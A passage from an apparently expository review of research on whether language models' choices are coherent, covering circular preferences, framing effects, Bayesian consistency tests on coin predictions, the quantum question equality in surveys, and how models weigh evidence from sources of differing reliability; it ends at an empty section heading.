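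Someone with incomplete preferences faces a milder version of this problem. If she has no ranking of an apple and an orange, she might trade the apple for the orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple. But her preferences don't require her to make both trades, and she can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up, so some dependence on history protects her. A model can do the same only if its earlier trades are in the context window.

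*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests seven open models for circular choices. The models repeatedly compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

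Their statistical test used a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then i should beat k at least as often as in either of those comparisons:

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk).

The models violated this condition by more than random noise around a single ranking would produce, even when the researchers fixed the prompt and the order of the options. Order effects therefore cannot fully explain the violations.

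Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may come from a mixture of rankings, each of them coherent. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time:

A > B > C, B > C > A, C > A > B.

A model that uses the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B equally often will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Its overall preferences are circular although each ranking is consistent, as can happen when three people vote. Mixtures of rankings often predicted models' new choices better than a single ranking did. But this does not show that the models hold several sets of values, because describing some models' answers about city populations also took several rankings, and only one ranking of populations is correct.

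The dean could still money-pump a model with a mixture of rankings if it draws a new ranking for every offer, because he can repeat each offer until it accepts. If the model keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, he cannot money-pump it within that conversation. Researchers could tell these cases apart by offering the same trades in one conversation and in separate ones.

Other studies found fewer problems. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of the old Llama 2 and 3 models and found that their choices were generally transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C. The investment choices in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* were also almost perfectly transitive, perhaps because two numbers described each investment completely.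 Longer reasoning may also help. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which models often broke the axioms of expected utility theory, but much less often when they reasoned for longer. It also warns that a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing bad aims.

Even when a violation is clear, we may not know what went wrong. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives the example of the Allais paradox, a pattern in how people choose between gambles. Most theorists think these choices break the rule that a component shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. The philosopher Isaac Levi kept that rule and explained the choices by dropping the assumption that people have a complete ranking of their options.

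### Responding to context known to be uninformative

Suppose a user tells a model that a coin toss decided the order of two paint colors, and the model still picks whichever comes second. Its choice is no longer a reasonable inference from the order, provided that the model understood the statement and had reason to believe it.

Whether context dependence is irrational depends heavily on what the chooser knows. Fisher imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches and is unimpressed by Tully's, without realizing that both names refer to the same man. The student lacks a fact but is not irrational. Under Fisher's version of the invariance principle, a person may judge one thing differently under two descriptions if, as far as they know, the descriptions could apply to different things or situations, and that difference would justify the judgments.

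People who favor the inference reading should accept this standard, because it removes the information they use to explain the effect. Those who favor the construction reading would apply it only where the chooser's values rank the two colors.

Researchers also need to know how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) asked seven models for advice on risky decisions described in terms of either gains or losses, and generated three answers to each version. Answers differed much more between the two versions than between repetitions of the same one, so random variation does not explain the effect.

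Wording also becomes less informative when readers are given the facts they might otherwise guess from it. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models choosing between a safe option and a gamble could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with further details. The gap between choices under the gain and loss wordings shrank in most models, but it fell within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Ten combinations still showed a clear effect, and six were inconclusive. This counts against the idea that the models were just filling in missing facts. However, most of the added details made the gamble look worse, so the cards did more than remove ambiguity. The study tested only models that answer directly, and it cites other work in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to this kind of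 wording.

### Responding out of proportion

An agent can be right to respond to context and still respond too much. Suppose a model would advise paying $200 a night for a hotel if it is good and $100 if it is bad, and thinks the two equally likely. It should advise paying up to $150. The user then mentions that a friend liked the hotel, which is 1.5 times as likely if the hotel is good. The odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%, so the limit should rise to

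0.6 × $200 + 0.4 × $100 = $160.

If the model's answer is $190, it is acting as though the hotel has a 90% chance of being good. That would be justified only if the friend's remark were nine times as likely for a good hotel as for a bad one.

A yes-or-no choice would be a poor test of whether a model's answer changes in proportion to the evidence, because weak evidence can properly reverse a close decision. At a price of $155, for example, the friend's remark should change the model's advice from "don't book" to "book". Prices and probabilities are more useful because they show how far the answer moved.

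The standard assumes that we know how strong the evidence is and what the model believed beforehand. Someone defending the $190 answer could say the model has good reason to trust friends' opinions of hotels. On the construction reading, the person's values may also allow a range of movement rather than a single correct amount. Probability theory sets further conditions on how an agent's answers should change over a sequence of questions.

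### Whether people stand by both answers

Kahneman and Tversky eventually let the person making the decision judge whether two versions of a problem were different enough to justify different choices. This avoids having a researcher decide what someone else may care about. They also reported that people who gave conflicting answers to the disease problem were puzzled by the conflict and wanted to be consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues say that Kahneman and Tversky offered only anecdotes as evidence.

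Frisch (1989), in *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, collected some data. She gave 31 students both versions of nine problems, separated by other questions, then showed them each pair together and asked whether the two versions should be treated the same. These are five of the nine:

| What differed between the versions | Gave different answers | Said the versions should be treated differently |
|---|---|---|
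| Lives saved or lives lost | 65% | 10% |
| A rich dessert that you paid for or got free | 39% | 23% |
| Saving $5 on a $125 jacket or a $15 calculator | 52% | 43% |
| Buying a beer from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery | 55% | 60% |
| Selling your own old wine or buying the same kind | 77% | 80% |

Students mostly saw their answers about lives as a mistake, but not their answers about wine. Frisch calls the first a true framing effect and the second a pseudo framing effect, since people who think the difference matters are rejecting the researcher's rule. The 65% may exaggerate the inconsistency, because students answered the disease problem on a ten-point scale, so even a small change could count as a different answer.

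Her later research found less agreement about the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues report that in her 1993 paper, among people who had answered the two versions differently, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the versions should be treated the same.

McKenzie and colleagues asked about this in three experiments, including the one about a doctor's choice of words. In another, participants rated how lean ground beef was, once when it was described as 85% lean and once as 15% fat, and 45% gave different ratings. When they saw the descriptions side by side, only 15% of all participants changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. Those who had done so averaged 6.4, and the rest 3.3. After everyone had read arguments for both views, only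 2% changed their ratings of the beef.

In the third experiment, which used a version of the disease problem, 71% of people chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved and 55% when it was about deaths. About 20% chose differently under the two wordings. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the reasonableness of responding differently at 1.3, while the others rated it at 0.1. Arguments again had almost no effect. The results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question, and people who had given two different answers may have wanted to defend them.

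Other evidence suggests that people do want to be consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, many changed the choice. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes a criticism of this design. The experimenters presented the standard rules alongside nonsensical ones, which may have made the standard rules look more attractive than they would alone.

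Seeing both versions also differs from thinking harder about one. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, found that asking people to justify their choices did not reduce framing effects. Fisher objects that putting the versions side by side creates a new context, in which people may understand the words differently. Someone who reads only that a player "made 40%" of his shots may take it to mean at least 40%. Next to "missed 60%", it more naturally means exactly 40%. The judgment people make after seeing both versions is therefore not automatically the correct one for when they had seen only one.

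### Whether a model's own verdict counts

A researcher could show a model two of its conflicting answers and ask whether the difference was a mistake. But the model's verdict would also depend on context, and the model may infer from the comparison that the researcher is studying framing. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that this kind of knowledge can greatly change a model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B almost always chose the certain option under both wordings when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model chose that option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. It may have been acting out the result that such experiments are known for. Similarly, a model could call its conflicting answers a mistake because textbooks describe such conflicts that way.

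A model might also agree with whatever the user seems to think. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments that it had scored itself. After training, reversing the options changed its verdict on difficult dilemmas in 6.6% of pairs, down from 14.3%, but it accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Passing an order test would therefore be a poor reason to trust the model's assessment of its own consistency.

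People's verdicts also depend on context, but participants in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments mostly kept their verdicts after reading opposing arguments. A model's verdict would deserve more weight if it also stayed the same when researchers changed the wording, reversed the order of the two answers and argued for each side. The verdict should also predict how the model answers new pairs of questions that aren't labeled as a test. A person who decides she made a mistake can try to avoid it next time, but a model usually can't access its earlier verdict in a new conversation.

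When a model chooses a hotel for a user, the user's judgment also matters, because the user's values are at stake. If the user would consider the difference between two recommendations a mistake, the model's endorsement of both does little to justify them.

### What each reading predicts

The three readings make different predictions under each standard:

| Standard | Incoherence reading | Inference reading | Construction reading | Test for a model |
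|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never choose an option that is worse in every relevant respect | Context sometimes leads the model to the worse option | The model avoids the worse option unless it misunderstands the question | The model avoids the worse option, because its values rank the two | List every relevant respect, make one option worse in all of them, and vary the earlier conversation |
| Avoid circular choices when no new information arrives | Circles remain, and the model pays for trades that return it to the start | Circles disappear once the information stays fixed | The model may switch between unranked options but has few circles of clear preferences | Offer trades with a small fee, with earlier trades visible and hidden |
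| Ignore context known to be uninformative | The effect remains after the model learns that the context is random | The effect mostly disappears | The effect remains for close or unranked options only | Attribute the same context to a user's choice or to a random draw, and compare with repeated answers |
| Respond in proportion to the evidence | The size of the change has little to do with the strength of the evidence | Stronger evidence produces a larger change, roughly as Bayes' rule requires | The change depends partly on what the context brings to mind, within limits set by lasting values | Vary the reliability of an earlier statement and measure changes in prices or probabilities |
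| Stand by both answers after comparing them | The model rejects the difference, or its verdict changes with the wording | The model defends the difference with a reason that predicts its answers to new questions | The model accepts either answer for close options but not for lopsided ones | Show both answers, vary the wording and arguments, then test new pairs without naming the experiment |

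## What probability theory requires of answers given in sequence

An agent that gives each piece of evidence its proper weight should reach the same conclusion whatever order the pieces arrive in, as long as the order carries no information. Such evidence is called exchangeable. Coin tosses are the usual example, because a head followed by a tail reveals as much about the coin's bias as a tail followed by a head. Researchers have tested whether language models reach the same conclusion from exchangeable evidence in any order. They have also tested whether models show a regularity found in human surveys, where the share of people who give opposite answers to two questions hardly changes with the order of the questions.

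### Predicting a coin

Suppose an agent knows that a coin may be biased and starts out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads on the next toss should be

(h + 1) / (n + 2).

After two heads and a tail, this is 3/5, or 60%, whichever of the three tosses was the tail. The agent also gives the three possible orders the same probability in advance:

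- heads, heads, tails: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12
- heads, tails, heads: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12
- tails, heads, heads: 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12

Such an agent also satisfies a condition called the martingale property. If Z_i is the result of toss i, then for any later toss n + k,

P(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n).

In other words, given the tosses so far, the agent makes the same prediction for a distant toss as for the next one. It follows that the agent cannot expect its own prediction to rise or fall. At 60%, it thinks there is a 60% chance of a head, which would raise its prediction to 4/6, and a 40% chance of a tail, which would lower it to 3/6. The average is

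0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

If the average were 65%, the agent would know in advance that it was going to become more confident of heads, so it would have no reason to wait.

A model can pass a martingale test and still be sensitive to the order of its evidence. Suppose that after each coin toss it moves its predicted probability of heads a fifth of the way toward 100% for a head or toward 0% for a tail. Starting from 50%, a head and then a tail take it to 60% and then 48%, while a tail and then a head take it to 40% and then 52%. The model gives too much weight to the latest toss, yet it has the martingale property, because its expected next prediction always equals its present one.

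### Where models' predictions drift

In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the context window, without any change to the model's weights. Several researchers had proposed that models do this by something close to Bayes' rule. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports an early test of this proposal.

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to illustrate the problem. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a model to generate the rest one at a time, each based on the real patients and the invented ones so far. The invented patients contain no new information about the drug, so adding them should not change the model's predictions on average. If the predictions drift, the company's estimate will depend on how many patients the model has already invented. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective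 hallucination, because the model's predictions change in response to its own output.

Their experiments used simple artificial data and old models: Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4. They had each model continue a set of data many times and checked whether the continuations drifted more than a Bayesian agent's would by chance.

| Data in the prompt | Length of continuation | Result |
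|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 tosses | Most models stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 tosses | Departures were more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 numbers | Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly departed |
| 80 patients, with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 patients | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed |

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. On the coin tosses, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. The researchers suggest that training the later models to follow instructions may have made them worse at this task.

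Longer continuations are a harder test because the model has more chances to make a mistake. If it has a 1% chance of departing from the task at each toss, the chance that it does so at least once is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short continuations and removed outliers before testing for drift.

Calling drift "incoherent" can also mislead. A model's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its conditional probabilities for each item, so its probabilities for different sequences are always consistent with one another. A model that drifts treats the hundredth toss as different from the fifty-first, and this can be reasonable, just as a weather forecaster may reasonably put the chance of rain at 30% for tomorrow and 50% for a day next month. Drift is a mistake only if the information available to the model gives good reason to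 think that the tosses are all alike.

*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) treats whether a model is Bayesian as a matter of degree. The paper accepts that a model cannot be exactly Bayesian if its predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data. But the predictions may still be close, on average, to those of a Bayesian agent, and one can measure the difference as the extra bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. A model could fail a strict test of exchangeability and still predict almost as well as an ideal agent.

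### Answering the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on ordinary multiple-choice questions with two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They had each model answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the model's exact probability for each one at every step.

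The model's own answers give it no new evidence about the question, so its average probabilities should not change. In an example with Llama-3.1-8B, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues suggest that earlier answers show the model how uncertain it is. Identical answers indicate confidence and mixed answers indicate doubt, but one or two answers reveal very little.

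The drift shrank when the prompt began with up to five answers to the plain question, each collected in a separate request. Training the models to make their early predictions match their later ones reduced it further.

Llama's answers did not become more accurate as they settled down. Kim and colleagues treated the shares of each answer in the long sequence as Llama's settled view. On a test of common sense, this view was right on 50% of the questions, compared with 78% when Llama was asked the plain question once. With five answers supplied at the start, the settled view also reached 78%. Answers can therefore be stable but wrong, and Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but not sufficient. They also point out that a steady average does not establish even the martingale property, since drifts in opposite directions after different histories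 could cancel out.

The same principle applies to a model that reasons before it answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) compares a model's belief before and after reasoning and measures how well the starting belief predicts the change. A Bayesian agent's starting belief should not predict the change. If claims a model first rates as 70% likely end up at 80% on average, and those it first rates as 30% likely end up at 20%, its beliefs are moving further in the direction they already leaned, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. This version of the test does not need exchangeable data, because it tracks belief in a single claim rather than comparing predictions about different events.

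### Why these tests bear only indirectly on preferences

These tests cover only predictions, so an agent could pass all of them and still have no stable preferences. But if an agent's values are fixed, the expected value of each option is an average weighted by probabilities, so that average also should not drift in a predictable direction.

The earlier example of the sales table and the letter shows why this holds for expected values but not for choices. With the figures used there (a 40% chance of questions about rounding if the user needs the table, and 10% if they need the letter), the model should expect those questions 25% of the time. They would raise the probability of needing the table from 50% to 80%, and their absence would lower it to 40%. The average is

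0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%,

exactly where the model started. But the model switches to the table only above 60%, so it always picks the letter without an earlier conversation and picks the table a quarter of the time after one. A researcher who looked for drift in the model's choices would find it, although the model had handled the evidence perfectly.

Probability theory also does not specify how much weight each consideration should get. On the construction reading, an earlier conversation can change these weights without changing any belief, so expected values could drift without the model mishandling any evidence.

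The other limitation is that ordinary conversation is not exchangeable. "Book the cheaper hotel" followed by "Actually, book the one near the station" becomes a different request if the two sentences are swapped. People correct themselves, and each message usually responds to the one before. A model that ignored the order would misunderstand its users, so we cannot take an order effect in conversation as a departure from Bayes' rule. A fair test needs to use exchangeable evidence, such as several independent reviews of a hotel, and give the model reason to know that the evidence is exchangeable.

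### A regularity in people's answers

The regularity in human surveys concerns pairs of yes/no questions. Let p_AB(yes, no) be the share of people who answer yes and then no when question A comes first, and let p_BA be the corresponding share when B comes first. The QQ equality, short for "quantum question", is

p_AB(yes, no) + p_AB(no, yes) = p_BA(yes, no) + p_BA(no, yes).

The chance that a person gives different answers to the two questions is the same whichever question comes first, even if the order changes the share of people who say yes to each. The Clinton and Gore poll closely fits this pattern. The table shows Wang and Busemeyer's figures for the 879 people who answered yes or no to both questions.

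| Answers | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.490 | 0.563 |
| Yes to Clinton only | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Yes to Gore only | 0.177 | 0.199 |
| No to both | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Different answers (the two middle rows, before rounding) | 0.221 | 0.225 |

When the poll asked about Gore first, more people said they trusted both men and fewer said they trusted neither, but the rate of disagreement barely changed. This poll alone is weak evidence for the equality, because the standard error of the difference is nearly three percentage points. The main evidence comes from *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), which found strong support for the equality in 70 national surveys and two laboratory experiments. Each survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants.

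Wang and Busemeyer had predicted the equality from the mathematics of quantum measurement, although Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer, according to Inside Science. Their theory represents a person's state of belief as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. Giving an answer turns the arrow to that answer's direction, so the person answers the next question from a different state of belief.

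In their simplest example, 70% of people would say yes to Clinton if asked about him first, and 96% would say yes to Gore if asked about him first. The two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart, so a person who has just answered either question has a 50% chance of giving the opposite answer to the other. The disagreement rate is therefore 50% in both orders, while approval of whichever man comes second falls to 50%.

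The equality has limits even in people. It concerns pairs of questions with two answers each and, according to Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality*, is very unlikely to extend further. Costello and Watts (2018), in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, note that it does not appear to hold when the questions are not consecutive. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, tested it on seven tasks in which people read a short description of a person and answered two questions about them. They could clearly reject it for one task, about a fictional woman called Linda, in which 55% of participants gave different answers to the two questions in one order and 35% in the other. With a less cautious statistical standard, they would have rejected it for three.

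### Passing the test by copying

Satisfying the QQ equality doesn't mean that a model's order effects are sensible. As Kang shows, an agent can satisfy it by sometimes copying its last answer. Suppose the agent approves of Clinton 50% of the time and Gore 68% of the time when asked about that man first. On the second question, it repeats its previous answer 30% of the time, whatever that answer was. Otherwise, it answers as if the second question had come first.

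The agent can give two different answers only when it does not copy, which happens 70% of the time. If Clinton comes first, the chance of disagreement is

0.7 × (0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68) = 0.35.

If Gore comes first, it is

0.7 × (0.68 × 0.50 + 0.32 × 0.50) = 0.35.

The equality holds exactly. Yet approval of the man asked about second has changed:

- Gore falls from 68% to 0.7 × 68% + 0.3 × 50% = 62.6%.
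- Clinton rises from 50% to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 68% = 55.4%.

Each figure shifts by about five points, in the same direction as in the real poll, although the agent has inferred nothing from the first question and has no reason to repeat itself.

An equally thoughtless agent can fail the test. If it repeats a first answer of "no" 40% of the time but a first answer of "yes" only 20% of the time, the disagreement rate is 0.332 with Clinton first and 0.368 with Gore first. The result depends on whether the agent copies "yes" and "no" at the same rate, which has nothing to do with whether its answers are sensible.

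People do not seem to be copying in this simple way. Copying brings two approval rates closer together, but in a 1995 poll about the politicians Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, the gap widened. Among people who answered both questions, Gingrich's rating fell from 48% when he came first to 41% when he came second, and Dole's rose from 69% to 71%. The disagreement rates for the two question orders were 0.403 and 0.406, so the equality still held. Simple copying also predicts the largest shifts where the two approval rates are furthest apart, but Kang reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the predicted and actual effects in the human data.

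Other explanations within ordinary probability theory remain possible. Costello and Watts derive the equality from a model in which people estimate probabilities with random errors and the first question primes the second. *Classic-Probability Accounts of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects in Human Judgments* proposes a more general class of models in which people repeat earlier choices. The equality therefore does not establish that people's judgments follow quantum rules or that people are drawing sensible inferences.

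Sensible inference can also break the equality. In a 1999 poll, Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Before each question, the interviewer explained why the player was banned: Rose for allegedly gambling on games, and Jackson for allegedly taking money to fix the 1919 World Series. The disagreement rate was 34% when Rose came first and 19% when Jackson did. Wang and Busemeyer had expected the equality to fail here because people learned something between the two questions. On the inference reading, such information should change an answer, so a model that fails the test may be responding well.

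### Trying the test on a language model

Kang tried the test on one small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. He asked the first question and read the model's probabilities for the two answers. For each answer, he then wrote it into the conversation as the model's own reply and asked the second question. He multiplied the probability of each first answer by the probabilities of the second answers that followed it. This gave the joint probability of every pair of answers, including pairs that the model would rarely have produced itself.

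Ten of the 18 question pairs came from old surveys, three were survey questions with the names changed in case the model had memorized the originals, and five were new. Kang also repeated eight of the pairs with the model playing a survey respondent in the year of the original poll.

The equality failed for 13 of the 18 pairs, but this count means little because the model almost always put nearly all its probability on one answer. Kang called a pair saturated if one answer got more than 99% of the probability in over half of the measurements. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated, and so were seven of the eight with the model in the role of a respondent.

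In a poll of people, a 50% approval rate means that about half of them said yes, and a small change in context changes a few people's answers. When a model is nearly certain of each answer, a change in context either leaves the answer the same or reverses it. Suppose the model answers yes to both questions in one order and no to both in the other. Both answers have reversed, but the rate at which they disagree with each other is 0 in both orders, so the model passes the test. If only one of the two answers reverses, the disagreement rate rises from 0 to 1, and the model fails as badly as possible.

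One of Kang's pairs came close to the first case. In one order, the model said yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it always said no to both. The equality held, although the probability of yes on each question differed by 39 percentage points between the two orders.

The answer labels mattered too. In 13 of the pairs, the options were labeled A and B, and Kang ran each pair again with the letters swapped. For four of these pairs, the equality held with one labeling but not the other. In another pair, the difference between the two disagreement rates was −0.56 with one labeling and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 misrepresents both.

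Kang concludes that before interpreting a result, researchers should establish that the model's probabilities are spread out enough to resemble survey responses and that swapping the labels does not change the result. His pilot covers one model and one way of asking, so other models may be less certain or less affected by labels.

Sampling more answers from the same model would not create anything like a population of different respondents. A researcher could get closer by combining several models or personas, but would have to report the results for each one. If changing the order raises the disagreement rate for one persona and lowers it for another, the combined answers can satisfy the equality even though neither persona's answers do.

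## Whether models weigh earlier text by what it tells them

If a model's answers change with context because it is drawing inferences, informative context should change them more than uninformative context, and context that the model identifies as containing no information should not change them at all. Several recent experiments vary how informative the context is. Most concern factual judgments or advice rather than the model's own preferences, but they test whether models can weigh context by how informative it is, which the inference explanation assumes.

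### Copying choices that reveal no preference

For *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih ran two studies with the equally valuable currencies mentioned earlier, Tenits and Tanas. One study used a prompt in which people chose a smaller number of Tenits over a larger number of Tanas, such as 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. These people must like Tenits better, since they value one Tenit at more than 12/11 of a Tana.

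In the other study, people chose the larger amount, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone who valued the currencies equally would. The most informative of the four choices listed, 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas, shows only that people don't value a Tana at more than about 1.015 Tenits. Half of the sessions in each study swapped the currency names.

The models then chose between a lottery, which paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, and a guaranteed amount of one currency. Each study had 400 sessions, split between GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models took the guaranteed amount more often when it was in the currency people had chosen. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.61 in the first study, where people's choices revealed a preference, and 0.72 in the second, where they revealed almost nothing. The paper later gives 0.82 for the first study, but with either figure the effect was about as large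 in the second. In every session of the second study, GPT-4o also wrote that people preferred the currency they had chosen.

This looks like a plain failure of inference, but the wording of the prompt partly justifies it. In both versions, the list of choices came after a statement that people "tend to treat them differently", which already suggests that people prefer one currency. A person who then lists four choices of Tenits and none of Tanas presumably has a reason. The test would be fairer without that statement.

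Following people's preference also loses nothing when the guaranteed amount is 10 units, because both options are then worth the same. In the study where people had a real preference, 37.5% of sessions followed it at that amount. When the guaranteed amount was only 5 units, half of what the lottery was certain to pay, 17.0% did. The loss therefore had some effect on the models' choices, as it would for someone whose preferences form within limits. But if the currencies are equal in value, taking 5 units instead of 10 violates dominance.

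### How much a larger sample counts

Yechiam and Tarabeih also varied how much evidence supported a report. They described an experiment on coin-toss bets, in which people could win $6 on tails or lose between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version of the description, people were cautious, and about 60% rejected a bet to win $6 or lose $5. In the other version, 80% accepted it. The description gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583.

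When the models then decided which bets to take themselves, their choices shifted toward the attitude in the report, and the number of participants made no significant difference. After the cautious report, Qwen weighted losses 1.74 times as heavily as gains on average, whichever sample size the prompt mentioned. After the bolder report, the ratio was 0.94 with the large sample and 0.93 with the small one.

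Equal influence is not always a mistake. Suppose someone knows almost nothing about how people respond to such bets, so that their prior opinion is worth only two observations, one for and one against. On hearing that 40% of people accepted the bet, they should estimate that about 40% of people in general would accept, whether the sample was 43 or 10,583. If their prior opinion is worth 100 observations, evenly split, the estimates come apart:

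- 43 people: (50 + 17.2) / (100 + 43) = 47%
- 10,583 people: (50 + 4,233.2) / (100 + 10,583) = 40%

GPT-4o and Qwen were trained on a large literature on attitudes to losses, so the size of the sample should probably have affected their answers somewhat. But the models were making their own choices rather than predicting people's, and it is not obvious how much other people's caution should influence those choices.

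The report influenced a model's choices most when the model was nearly indifferent. When GPT-4o answered about all the bets together instead of one at a time, the report affected only the bet with equal gains and losses. This fits the construction reading, on which context decides only close choices.

Newer models have done better at weighing evidence by its amount, at least in a simpler task. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave models either a full record of coin tosses or a one-line summary of the counts, followed by new tosses. They wanted to know how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. If π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in m new tosses, the model's final estimate is roughly

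p = c + aπ + Sκ,

and the old evidence is worth w = m × a/S tosses. A Bayesian agent that starts with every bias equally likely, then sees 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, has a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, so w is 64.

Nine open models treated 64 tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 when given the full record, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The smallest models often gave a summary of 64 tosses little more weight than a summary of 8, which resembles the result with 43 and 10,583 people.

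Three of the open models did much better when they reasoned before answering. They wrote down the old counts, added the new ones, and gave the old evidence a weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. Two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave it a weight close to 64 in both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Li and colleagues suggest that a model keeps no running count of its evidence and works out the weight each time from the text it rereads. If so, a model may weigh evidence well only when it can write the amount down, and an earlier conversation about spreadsheets has no obvious amount to write down.

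### Reliable sources and repeated reports

A sensible agent should also give more weight to a source with a better record. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that, for a yes/no question, a report from a source that is right with probability q should shift the agent's log-odds by at most log(q / (1 − q)), which is zero for a source that is right half the time.

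Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested whether models apply this idea. In their made-up scenarios, two sources contradict each other. One was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same. With nothing else to separate the sources, the model should side with the one with the better record, so the swap should reverse its choice.

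They also varied when an event happened and where the prompt mentioned it. A later event can matter because things change, but its place in the text should not matter once the prompt gives the times. The table shows how often each model could identify the better source when asked directly, and how many percentage points its choices moved after each change. The sign in the last column shows only the direction of the move.

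| Model | Identified better source | Source records exchanged | Event times changed | Text order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |

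GPT-6 Sol behaved almost exactly as the inference reading predicts. It responded fully to the source's record and the time of the event, and was unaffected by the order of the text. Qwen3.5-27B responded strongly to the order but did not respond to the source's record. It could identify the better source, but failed to use that information in its answers.

Small changes to the prompt altered how Qwen3.5-27B weighed evidence. When Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts, the effect of the source's record rose from 1 point to about 26, and it reached 64 with an explicit rule for weighing evidence. Restating the facts also reduced the order effect from 42 points to 7, while adding irrelevant text of the same length reduced it to 16. A researcher who tested only the original prompt would have underestimated the model's ability to use evidence.

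Qwen3.5-27B was better at distinguishing repetition from new evidence. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2 points. Adding a second speaker moved them by about 6 points if the speaker passed on the same observation, and by 59 if the speaker had made a separate one. Similarly, a person who hears the same rumor from two friends should give the second friend's account more weight if the friends heard it from different places.

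How much models trust a source also depends on how the source explains its success. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), informants had identical records of correct forecasts, but some credited a spirit and others a measuring post. On questions about the natural world, every model gave less weight to the informants who credited a spirit. For two of the models, crediting intuition reduced trust about as much as crediting a spirit, so those two may have been discounting any method that nobody could check.

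### Passages that do not apply

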